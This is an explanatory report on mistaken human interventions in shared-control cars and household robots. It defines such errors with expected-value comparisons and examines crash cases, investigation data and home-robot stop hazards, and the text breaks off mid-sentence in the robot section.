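# Mistaken human intervention in self-driving cars and home robots, and AI policies that plan for it

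## Shared control and what counts as a mistaken intervention

In shared control, a person and an AI can both control the same machine. For example, a driver on a highway lets the car steer, brake and accelerate, but can take the wheel at any moment. A household robot clears the dinner table while its owner watches, ready to stop it or tell it to leave the wine glasses alone. Sometimes the person will overrule the machine when it was about to do the better thing. Designers who want an AI to plan for these mistakes first need a way to tell a bad intervention from a good one.

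Researchers do not agree on what to call the arrangement. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, note that no single definition of shared control holds across fields. Roboticists often prefer "shared autonomy", which *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies to any framework that distributes control authority between operator and system. In some designs control passes whole from one party to the other. In others the machine mixes the two commands continuously, and the usual formula for the mixture, as Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give it, is a weighted sum:

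u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_AI

Each u is a command, such as a steering angle or the speed of a gripper, and α is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.8 and the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees while the AI steers straight ahead, the blended command is 2 degrees. An override, in which the person's action replaces the AI's, is equivalent to setting α to 0. The person's command can still be restricted, as in *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), where a grip button replaces the blended command with the operator's but limits on workspace, speed and force remain.

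### Who drives and who supervises

In a car, the person's job depends on the level of automation. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2 and 4 matter most for interventions.

At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, but the person remains the driver. SAE International explains that a Level 2 feature can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to supervise it and watch for the rest. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla refers to it as Level 2, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US accident investigator.

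A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task within set conditions of place, weather and speed. If it fails or reaches the edge of those conditions, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself. Nobody needs to supervise, and whoever sits in the driver's seat is a passenger. (Level 3 lies between: the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request.)

A person's power to overrule the system depends on its level of automation. A Level 2 system has to disengage immediately when the driver wants it to, but a Level 4 system may delay. SAE International gives the examples of a car halfway round a tight curve and a car in a high-speed convoy, where the gaps may be too small for a human driver to manage safely. Some driverless cars have no steering wheel for a person to take. Tesla's Cybercab, in commercial service in Austin since September 3, 2026, lacks a permanently attached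 steering wheel and pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), an inquiry by the US road-safety regulator. For vehicles without driver controls, SAE International envisages something like an emergency lever that makes the system pull onto the shoulder or stop in its path.

A driving automation level describes what the manufacturer designed one feature to do, so no test can measure it. A single car may offer Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in a car park, so anyone judging an intervention has to find out which feature was running at the time. Home robots don't have numbered levels, but the owner's role also changes with the task. An owner might stand by to supervise while the robot handles knives, then leave for work while it mops the floor.

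### Forms of intervention

An intervention is any human input that changes or stops what the AI would have done. It takes several forms.

| Form | Car | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The driver turns the wheel and the car follows the driver | The owner takes hold of the arm and guides it |
| Stop | A passenger pulls the emergency lever | The owner presses the stop button |
| Correction | The driver sets a lower speed and the car drives on | The owner names a different shelf and the robot carries on |
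| Answer to a query | A distant assistant tells a halted car that the object ahead is an empty bag | The owner confirms that a carton is rubbish |
| Teleoperation | A distant driver steers a broken-down shuttle back to its depot | A technician works the arm from an office |

The empty bag is SAE International's example of remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself. Teleoperation means directly driving or handling a machine from a distance. SAE calls this remote driving and avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. In the bag example, nobody touches a brake or a wheel, yet an assistant who misjudges the object sends the car into something solid. Wrong advice can therefore be a mistaken intervention, just as grabbing the wheel can.

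Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" more narrowly, for temporary changes after which the automatic process resumes. This excludes the emergency stop, which shuts the system down and forces a restart. The narrower sense is useful for designing a control, but the wider one is better for finding mistakes, because switching a system off can do harm long after the reason for doing so has passed. For example, Herrmann describes truck drivers who turn off an automatic brake assistant because it brakes for cars merging in front of them, then sometimes forget to turn it back on.

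Herrmann also ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. Pausing a self-parking car until a group of preschoolers has passed requires deciding only when to resume. Taking over the parking requires continuous control. Changing a threshold or a rule requires predicting how the machine will behave afterwards, so misunderstanding the machine can do the most damage in this case. He derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan actions and has not tested it experimentally.

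### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Calling an intervention mistaken means comparing what would happen with it and without it. *Multi-View Decision Processes*, a 2017 conference paper by Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, makes that comparison for a person who "might incorrectly override the AI". It uses the standard terms of decision theory, which are easiest to follow in a highway driving example.

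The *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as the car's lane and speed, the vehicles around it, and a wet patch ahead. An *action* is something an agent can do in that state, such as changing lane. A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An agent's beliefs about these chances make up its *world model*. The *reward* is a number that scores how good a state is. A *shared reward* is one that both the person and the AI have as their goal.

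Rewards arrive over time, and a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later ones count for less. The total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 10 that comes ten steps after the first reward adds about 6 to the total. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The *expected value* of a policy is the average total over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

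This example uses invented numbers and no discounting. A car is in the fast lane, and its policy is to stay there. Arriving early scores 10, arriving late by the slow lane scores 6, and a crash scores −1000. The true chance of a crash is 1 in 1000 in the fast lane and, for simplicity, zero in the slow lane.

Staying in the fast lane: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1000) = 8.99

Moving to the slow lane: 6

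The driver, however, believes that the chance of a crash is 1 in 100. She therefore values the fast lane at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −0.1, far less than 6, so she takes the wheel and moves over. She scores outcomes as the AI does and reasons correctly from what she believes, but her override still lowers the expected value by 2.99.

The two lanes are worth the same at a crash probability of about 0.4 per cent, so overestimating the danger fourfold is enough to produce the error. But a false belief does not by itself make an intervention mistaken. If the true probability were 0.5 per cent, the fast lane would be worth 4.95 and moving over would be right, even though the driver's estimate would still be twice the true figure.

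### The definition

A mistaken intervention is a deliberate intervention with a worse expected result, by the shared reward and the true workings of the world, than letting the AI continue. In symbols, for an intervention in state s:

V(intervene, s) < V(AI continues, s)

Both values use the shared reward and the true transition probabilities. Several parts of this need care in use.

Whether an intervention is mistaken depends on how it compares with what the AI would actually have done, which may be far from ideal. If a car is about to hit a barrier and the driver swerves clumsily away, the intervention is not mistaken, even if braking would have been better.

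Whether an intervention was mistaken depends on the actual probabilities, whatever the human or the AI believed them to be. Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that the AI has the correct model. That is a fair way to isolate human error in theory, but an investigator of a real crash can't assume it. If the car's estimate of the danger was wrong, a simulation built on that estimate will make good overrides look like mistakes.

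Someone must also decide what the state includes. In the 2017 model both parties observe it fully, but on a real road the driver may see a cyclist whom the cameras miss. A workable rule is to include whatever the sensors detected or the person could perceive at the time, and to exclude anything learned later.

Finally, the comparison leaves out the intervention cost, which is the effort or loss from the override itself, regardless of its consequences. That cost belongs in the total when a designer chooses a policy. If the definition also included it, every unnecessary tap on the brake would be a mistaken intervention, and the term would be too broad to be useful.

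### Hard cases at the boundary

A human override can be justified and still end badly. Suppose a ball rolls out between two parked cars, the self-driving car does not slow, and the driver brakes hard. No child follows, and a van runs into the back of the car, so the override causes the only damage. Suppose also that braking removed a 1 in 20 chance of hitting a child, with a harm of 1000, and created a 1 in 10 chance of a rear-end collision, with a harm of 50. Braking then removed an expected harm of 50 and added one of 5, so it was justified. Mistaken overrides can also end well, and any list that starts from crashes will miss them.

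Accidental input is easy to recognise when a knee knocks the steering wheel. It is harder to recognise when a driver decides to brake but presses the accelerator. She chose to intervene and may have read the road perfectly, but the input still counts as accidental because it did not carry out her choice and correcting her beliefs would not have prevented it. Vehicle data may not be enough to tell an accidental input from an intended one. In the Texas crash that the NTSB notice describes, the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and investigators had not determined the cause when they published the notice in July 2026.

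An intervention can also be needless but harmless. Suppose a robot is carrying a plate across a tiled floor, and its owner presses stop because she is sure it is about to drop the plate. The robot's grip was firm, so her belief was false, but she restarts it and loses only ten seconds. If she does this forty times an evening, the robot is close to useless, even though no single stop is mistaken. A designer who counts only mistaken interventions would miss this problem, so needless ones should be counted separately.

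People also intervene because they care about something that the machine's scoring leaves out. Herrmann describes a driver who sees that her self-parking car will roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree, and who takes over to prevent it. Her prediction of where the wheels will go may match the car's exactly, but they do not share a reward, so the definition does not apply, and the fix is to change the car's goal. The test for a difference in values is whether she would still intervene if she knew the true probabilities. Suppose she wrongly believes that one pass of a wheel will kill the tree. If she would let the car park after learning the truth, her world model was at fault. If she would still keep the car off the roots, her values differ from the car's reward. She would move the wheel the same way in both cases, and software that scores her override with the car's own reward would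 mark both as mistakes.

### Why the override is there

Machines make errors that people catch. NHTSA investigators who reviewed crashes involving Full Self Driving (FSD) found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras' view, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. Another NHTSA file, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), concerns cars that went through red lights and covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. Level 2 automation depends on the driver to brake at such a light.

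Farhadi and colleagues give further reasons for keeping the person in charge of assistive robots. They argue that autonomous systems often lack common sense and a grasp of human values, and that human leadership preserves accountability and the user's sense of agency. Accountability and agency remain strong reasons for human control in the user's own home even as the machines improve and the argument from common sense weakens.

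Herrmann, drawing on work by Okamura and Yamada, describes over-trust as trust that exceeds a system's reliability and under-trust as trust that falls short of it. People who over-trust a machine fail to catch its errors, while people who under-trust it make needless and mistaken interventions. Correcting one problem can easily worsen the other.

How far to restrict overrides depends on how much each one gains or loses, as well as how many are mistaken. Suppose that, of 100 overrides, 90 are mistaken and lose 1 unit each, while 10 are justified and save 50 units each. Together, they produce a net gain of 410 units. A filter that blocked 80 of the mistaken overrides and only 2 of the justified ones would gain 80 units but lose 100. Alternatively, the AI could act so that fewer people feel the need to step in wrongly, with the override left fully in place. If this prevented 80 of the 90 mistaken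 overrides, the gain would be 80 units, minus whatever is lost by changing the AI's behaviour.

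## Finding and counting mistaken interventions on the road

Event recorders and cameras show most of what happened after a driver intervened. To judge whether the intervention was a mistake, someone also has to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and crash files often contain no such estimate.

### What an investigator has to establish

The investigator first works out who or what controlled the car at each moment. A log entry reading "system off at impact" is not enough to establish this, because the system may have shut itself off and left the driver to cope, or the driver may have switched it off by touching a control. The driver's action and the shutoff can also happen almost together. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers from Level 2 systems on ordinary roads. In 65.6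 per cent of takeovers involving the brake or steering wheel, the driver began to act while the system was still engaged. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, which a log that samples the pedals ten times a second can easily miss.

Next, the investigator decides whether the person meant to make the input, and then compares the result with what the car would have done without it. This comparison is fairly simple if the car was standing still, since it would probably have stayed where it was. In moving traffic, it usually takes a simulation.

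### Steering overrides that drivers did not intend

NHTSA has published a count of one kind of harmful driver input. The count comes from its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, an older Level 2 system that combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and following distance. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) records that the agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set 489 aside because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three categories.

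| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering input switched off Autosteer, apparently without the driver intending or noticing it | 111 | 0 |

In the 111 override crashes, the driver turned the wheel hard enough, or often enough, to cancel Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of those happened less than five seconds after the override, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The override probably caused these 43 crashes, since there was little time for anything else to go wrong. However, NHTSA did not simulate what Autosteer would have done on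 the same stretch of road, and a few of those cars might have left the lane anyway.

The evidence for the other 56 crashes is weaker. Investigators had video, event recorders and data logs for the crashes they analyzed in detail, but for these later ones they relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives. They had video and logs for only some, and assigned a confidence level where those were missing.

NHTSA's figure of 111 covers drivers who deactivated Autosteer "inadvertently or unknowingly", which includes both accidental and deliberate inputs. A driver who rests a heavy arm on the wheel has made an accidental input. Another may nudge the car away from a truck on purpose, believing that lane-keeping will resume afterwards. Mistaken interventions, as defined here, have to be deliberate, so only the second driver's action could be one, and only if it made the expected result worse. NHTSA does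 not separate the two kinds of input, so the 111 can't be used as a count of mistaken interventions.

The agency names the driver's inattention together with Autopilot's design as the key contributor. The competing systems it tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. An investigator can establish that a human input came immediately before a crash and still conclude that the manufacturer should have expected that input.

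Failing to intervene did far more harm. Investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of those, the hazard was visible for five seconds or more. Drivers braked less than a second before impact, or not at all, in 82 per cent of the incidents where the records showed their response. All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal. Making Autopilot harder to override would address mistaken interventions but might worsen the more harmful problem of drivers failing to intervene.

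### The Waymo motorcycle crash and its replay

On the morning of October 19, 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, with a test driver at the wheel. A car in the lane to its left began moving over to get around a box truck. The test driver took control and steered into the lane on the right, where a motorcyclist doing about 28 mph had just pulled out to overtake. The minivan's right rear corner collided with the motorcycle, and the rider went to the hospital. Waymo reported these details on a California DMV form, the *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*.

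Waymo then ran a counterfactual replay, a simulation of what the AI would have done if nobody had intervened. According to *The very human challenge of safe driving*, a post by Waymo's chief executive, the system had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle. In the simulation, it slowed down, moved slightly within its own lane and hit nothing.

A replay of this kind starts from the recorded scene at the moment of takeover, and the software drives the simulated car from there. Engineers also have to decide how other road users move, which is the weakest part of the method. The recorded paths of other vehicles are reliable only while the simulated car does roughly what the real one did. If the simulated car brakes where the real one swerved, a driver behind it might brake too, and engineers can't determine from the recording whether he would have.

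Errors also build up quickly. Wang and Zhou's study gives a sense of the scale, although it simulated human drivers who had just taken over behind another car, not an AI. When they used the leading car's real movements, the typical error in the simulated gap was about 0.35 metres over one second and 1.34 metres over five. When they had to predict the leading car's movements as well, the five-second error rose to 1.84 metres. An error that size matters because a lane change on a busy road may leave less than two metres to spare. Waymo could rerun its own software, which removes one source of error, but it had the same difficulty predicting the surrounding traffic.

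Waymo's conclusion depends only partly on the simulation. The motorcyclist was passing in a lane that the minivan would not have entered, so the two could have collided only if one of them left its lane. That part of the finding follows almost from geometry. The finding about the merging car, which the test driver believed was about to hit him, is less certain. Waymo reports that its system predicted that car's movements correctly and would have avoided it, but the post doesn't include traces, describe how the simulated car on the left behaved or give the number of runs. A single run without a collision shows only one possible outcome, so a fair test would repeat the replay many times and vary how sharply the other car cut in.

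Waymo also had an interest in the answer, since the replay meant that the error was a human employee's rather than its technology's. No outside party checked the replay in public. The takeover was probably mistaken, mostly because of the geometry, but it was understandable, since the driver had a fraction of a second to react and had not seen the motorcycle.

### A wrong answer at a school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in which the error can be identified without simulation. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent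 in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

Investigators know from the bus's cameras that the right answer was "Yes". They also have a good idea of what would have happened otherwise, because the car had already stopped and was waiting for advice. Passing children as they board a bus carries a risk that waiting does not, and here it saved only a little time. On the preliminary facts, the answer was a mistaken intervention, even though there was no crash and nobody was hurt.

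The reason the agent answered "No" is still unknown. Several human drivers had passed the bus by then, one after the car sent its question, and the agent may have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus was inactive. The agent may also have had a poor view on the screen. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its notice in March 2026.

Waymo's software was also at fault in this type of incident. Since the start of the school year, the Austin school district had been reporting Waymo cars that passed stopped buses, and on December 10, 2025, the company told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The number of illegal bus passings therefore doesn't measure how often remote staff gave wrong answers. Measuring that requires a record, for each incident, of whether the car requested help, what it asked and what the person replied. Even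 on January 12, the car would have had no reason to request help if its software had confidently recognized the flashing lights.

### Remote drivers and stuck cars

Waymo's remote staff advise the car, while Tesla's can also drive it, and Tesla has reported three crashes of its robotaxis during teleoperation. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes them. In July 2025, a remote operator took over a robotaxi that would not move forward and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, a third hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that the first two crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor behind the wheel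 and no passengers aboard.

At least two of these three crashes may not count as mistaken interventions, because the definition depends on what the AI would have done otherwise. In those cases the car was stuck, and without remote help it would have stayed there, perhaps blocking the road, until someone arrived in person. Taking over was reasonable if remote rescues usually succeed. The operators seem to have made a sound decision to intervene and then driven badly. A company that wanted fewer such crashes would look at the operators' camera views and training before asking them to intervene less often.

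A remote intervention that ends well produces no crash report. This explains why, as Electrek remarks, every intervention that appears in one ended in a collision. The article acknowledges that Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Three crashes in 30 interventions would be alarming, but three in 30,000 would suggest that teleoperation at walking pace is fairly safe.

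### The accelerator in Katy, Texas

In the fatal crash of June 19, 2026, what the car would have done is much clearer than what the driver intended. A man delivering food was using FSD in his Tesla Model 3 on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. According to the investigators' affidavit, as reported in KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026), the car slowed almost to a stop, and the driver pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed. Moments later the left turn signal came on, but instead of letting the car turn, he pressed the pedal harder until it reached 100 per cent. The car hit a kerb at 73 mph, left the ground and went through the front wall of a house, where it killed a 76-year-old woman.

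Some details still conflict. According to the affidavit, the car was signalling left, but NTSB describes a junction where through-traffic must turn right. A car slowing for a turn in either direction would not have reached the house at 73 mph, so pressing the pedal was clearly worse than leaving FSD alone.

Investigators have ruled out a stuck accelerator, interference from a floor mat and a mechanical malfunction. Medical tests showed no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and the driver tested negative for alcohol and common street drugs. He recalled changing the music and looking at the navigation screen. He also said he eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), although he denied having felt ill.

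That leaves open why he pressed the pedal. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter and argue that he overrode the speed on purpose. They point to searches on his phone from the weeks before, including "Tesla fsd too timid", which Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* quotes from the complaint. The searches explain the first press, at the stop sign, much better than they explain why anyone would hold the pedal to the floor for about six seconds while heading for a house.

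Electrek guesses that he panicked and hit the wrong pedal, because drivers who often hurry FSD along keep a foot over the accelerator. Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019) lends this some support. It describes a simulator test in which 40 people had to take over after the automation failed. More than three-quarters of them accelerated and steered instead of braking, and a third of that group later believed that they had braked. Drivers can evidently be wrong about what their own foot did, so neither a confident memory nor a missing one is good evidence of intention. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) quotes Tesla's head of AI as saying that the accelerator stayed pressed even after the crash. That would fit either a driver who thought he was braking or one who had lost consciousness.

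How to classify the input depends on its cause, which NTSB was still investigating in July 2026. If the driver meant to go faster and misjudged the road, the intervention was mistaken. If he meant to brake, the input was accidental, and if he was unconscious, he did not really intervene.

The word "overridden" is ambiguous because a driver can override one part of the system while another keeps working. Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) describes an earlier Autopilot lawsuit in which the evidence showed that pressing the accelerator suspends the automatic speed control but leaves Autosteer working. The post expresses uncertainty about whether FSD behaves the same way, but Electrek reports that it does, and that the driver sets the speed while FSD keeps steering. In the 111 Autopilot crashes, by contrast, the speed control was still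 working and nobody was steering. An investigator therefore has to record separately who controlled the speed and who controlled the steering.

### Overrides that leave no crash report

All of these cases came to light because something visible went wrong. Nobody files a report when a driver brakes for a shadow and the car behind stops in time, or when an override prevents a crash, so a collection of incidents cannot show whether people do more good than harm by intervening.

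Crash records are incomplete too. NHTSA found that Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only about 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag. If a driver cancels Autosteer and scrapes a barrier, the crash may never be counted. The records also lack exposure, the number of occasions on which a person could have intervened wrongly, so 111 crashes could come from a thousand careless touches of the wheel or from ten million.

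Researchers can get closer to counting mistaken interventions by recording ordinary driving and looking at every takeover. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 15,659 clips from 327 drivers, each showing the ten seconds before and after a driver-assistance system switched off. Most of the takeovers were calm. Where the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, the median time-to-collision (how long the two would take to touch if neither changed speed) was 14.9 seconds. Only 285 clips met the study's threshold for a critical event.

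A calm takeover may be needless, or the driver may be starting a turn that the system cannot make. The study's rules separate planned takeovers, such as those before a lane change, from those that the system's limits or an outside danger forced on the driver. Four experts checked 500 clips and agreed with the rules' classifications 84 per cent of the time. Most disagreements arose where a manoeuvre and a hazard occurred together, since video cannot show what the driver was thinking. The sample is also narrow, because many of the drivers are enthusiasts who had installed an open-source driving kit, and ten people supplied 40 per cent of the clips.

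The larger study from the same research group, by Wang and Zhou, examined what happened after the takeover. Its main result seems to reflect badly on drivers. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

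It does not follow that the drivers made things worse. Wang and Zhou give the rate at which time-to-collision changes as

d(TTC)/dt = −1 + s·b / c²

where s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how hard the driver is braking relative to the car in front. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the car is closing at 5 metres per second. Time-to-collision is then 6 seconds, and it keeps falling until b exceeds 25/30, or about 0.8 metres per second squared. A driver who needs half a second to build up that much braking will record a lower time-to-collision after taking over than before, even if the takeover prevents a crash. About three-quarters of these conflicts had resolved within five seconds.

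Wang and Zhou did not test whether the drivers were right, which would require replaying the same seconds with the system left on. But their review of 749 safety-critical cases suggests that many overrides were justified. The most common situation was a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead. In about 30 per cent of those cases, the vehicle was plainly visible on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The recordings do not show whether the car's controller had missed it, but a driver who brakes when closing rapidly on another vehicle has a good reason.

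Mistaken interventions are easier to identify in a simulator, because the experimenter knows what the automation would have done. In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024), 23 researchers from a Japanese automotive institute used a simulated Level 3 car that had to overtake a stopped vehicle on a two-lane street. The system could handle every version of the task, but the participants, who did not know this, took over in 57 of 276 overtakings (21 per cent).

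People intervened in 8 of 92 runs with no oncoming traffic, 15 with oncoming cars close together, and 34 with a single car far away. The distant car made people doubt that the system had detected it. It had, so this is a good example of a false belief about the machine leading to an override. Still, *needless* describes these takeovers better than *mistaken*, because the study did not estimate whether taking over raised the chance of a crash, and the people who took over usually finished the manoeuvre sooner than the automation.

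Intervention rates vary widely with the set-up. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports takeovers in 34 of 48 automated simulator drives, but participants had to arrive in under three minutes, so impatience may explain some of the takeovers. In *Do you trust me?*, most drivers did not intervene when a test vehicle they believed to be automated swerved around a sudden hazard. They had only a couple of hours' experience with it on public roads. The study attributes their inaction to trust, although it did not measure trust with a questionnaire.

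Drivers also take over in many cases out of preference. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) notes that at low levels of automation drivers start far more takeovers than the system does, and lists personal driving style among the main reasons. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier road study in which drivers made most of their takeovers to suit their own wishes, when traffic did not require them. These takeovers reflect a difference in values, so counting them as errors would inflate the number of mistaken interventions.

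### Why rarer AI errors make more overrides mistaken

The share of overrides that are mistaken depends on how often the AI errs as well as on how well people judge it. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from any road data. Suppose a person overrides 90 per cent of the AI's errors and 1 per cent of its sound actions, and that every override of a sound action is mistaken. Out of 100,000 situations:

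| AI errs in | Errors overridden | Sound actions overridden | Share of overrides that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 92% |

The person is equally skilled in every row. When the AI errs once in 1,000 situations, the person wrongly overrides 1 per cent of its sound actions, but there are so many of these that the mistaken overrides far outnumber the 90 good catches. For the same reason, most positive results are false when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease.

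The 92 per cent figure alone doesn't justify removing the override, because averting 90 errors may prevent more harm than the 999 mistakes cause. It does if the average averted error would have done more than 999/90, or about 11, times as much harm as the average mistaken override. On the road that condition may be easy to meet, since an averted error might be a collision with a pedestrian, while a mistaken override might cause a jolt and a few seconds' delay. But a single mistake like the one in Katy can do more harm than thousands of jolts, so the averages must include rare disasters.

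The answer is also sensitive to the two invented rates. If people overrode 21 per cent of sound actions, as Muslim and colleagues' participants did, averting one error would have to offset about 230 mistaken overrides for intervention to break even. That experiment focused on situations that invite doubt, so its rate is far too high for ordinary driving. The 90 per cent catch rate may also be too high. NHTSA's frontal crashes include cases where drivers missed hazards that were visible for five seconds or more, and people may watch less closely as errors become rarer. If they caught only half of the errors, the break-even value in the last row would rise from 11 to 20.

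AI drivers are moving down the table, at least relative to people. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an analysis from the US insurers' road-safety institute, found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The analysis measured crashes per mile rather than errors per situation, and the cars had nobody in the driver's seat to override them. But if supervised cars improve similarly and their drivers do not change their habits, a growing share of overrides will be mistaken.

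A company with complete logs could replace the invented rates with measured ones. It would draw overrides at random instead of starting from crashes, and replay each one many times with varied traffic. It would also need a random sample of situations in which nobody intervened, because only those include the AI errors that people failed to catch.

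## How interventions go wrong with household robots

A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, unlike a car, which rolls to a halt. Pressing the robot's stop button in a home can therefore cause an accident by itself. Anyone judging an intervention has to consider how the machine stops as well as what it was about to do.

### Which robots are in homes and who can intervene

General-purpose robots were still rare in homes in late 2026. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes the humanoids that may one day tidy a house as prototypes. NEO, a two-legged robot that 1X builds in California, is probably the closest to reaching ordinary customers. It is about 165 cm tall, weighs about 30 kg and can carry about 25 kg, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) adds that it has a soft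 body and moves slowly.

1X began taking pre-orders, promising home deliveries in 2026, according to its *NEO Home Robot*. The first robots from its new factory went to its own laboratory and home-testing programmes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. The company aimed to deliver to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

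Other makers are further behind or working on a small scale. The maker of the Nori A3, a customisable $1,688 robot, planned an autumn batch of 100 (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*). Xpeng's co-president expects its humanoid, Iron, to reach homes in one to two years (Poultney, 2026, *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*). Tuesday Labs is taking deposits for a two-legged tidying robot that it does not plan to deliver before 2028 (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Humanoid shipments passed 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, but theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth (Counterpoint Research figures, reported by HumanoidMegaHub).

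Disabled people have used wheelchair-mounted arms at home for years. 1X hopes that its NEO robot will eventually help elderly and disabled people too, but Abdullahi notes in *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that the company is still refining those uses.

A car's single driver's seat limits who can take over, but a resident, child, visitor or carer can each press a home robot's button, speak to it or push it. According to The Robot Report, owners of 1X's NEO can also schedule a company employee to guide the robot remotely through a chore it doesn't know. These people know different things. A carer may understand the resident's needs but not the robot, and a visitor may not realise that someone in an office is moving its arms.

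An IEEE study group led by Aaron Prather has proposed ranking robots by the people they have to deal with. Its report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), puts trained staff at level 2, untrained people at level 3, and children, older people and patients at level 4. A household can move from level 3 to level 4 when a grandchild comes to stay.

### How an intervention causes harm

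**Cutting the power.** Switching off a humanoid robot may make it fall and break someone's bone, even if the robot would do no harm by bumping into them. The average humanoid in the study group's database is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If it fails, it may fall on a pet, a toddler or an elderly person and trap them. A 30 kg robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has less than 4 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor, a fall releases up to 30 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 235 joules, roughly 60 times as much.

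Engineers have already encountered this problem at work sites. An earlier version of Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot, relied on a safety controller outside its body. If Digit lost its connection to the controller, it fell over, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. Agility later moved the controller on board and added a stop that brings Digit to rest before the power goes off.

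**Pushing or grabbing.** A robot standing on two feet tips when the push on it, multiplied by the height of the push, exceeds its weight multiplied by the distance from its centre of mass to the edge of its feet. For a 30 kg robot with 10 cm of foot in front of its centre of mass, a steady pull at a height of 1.2 metres needs to be only

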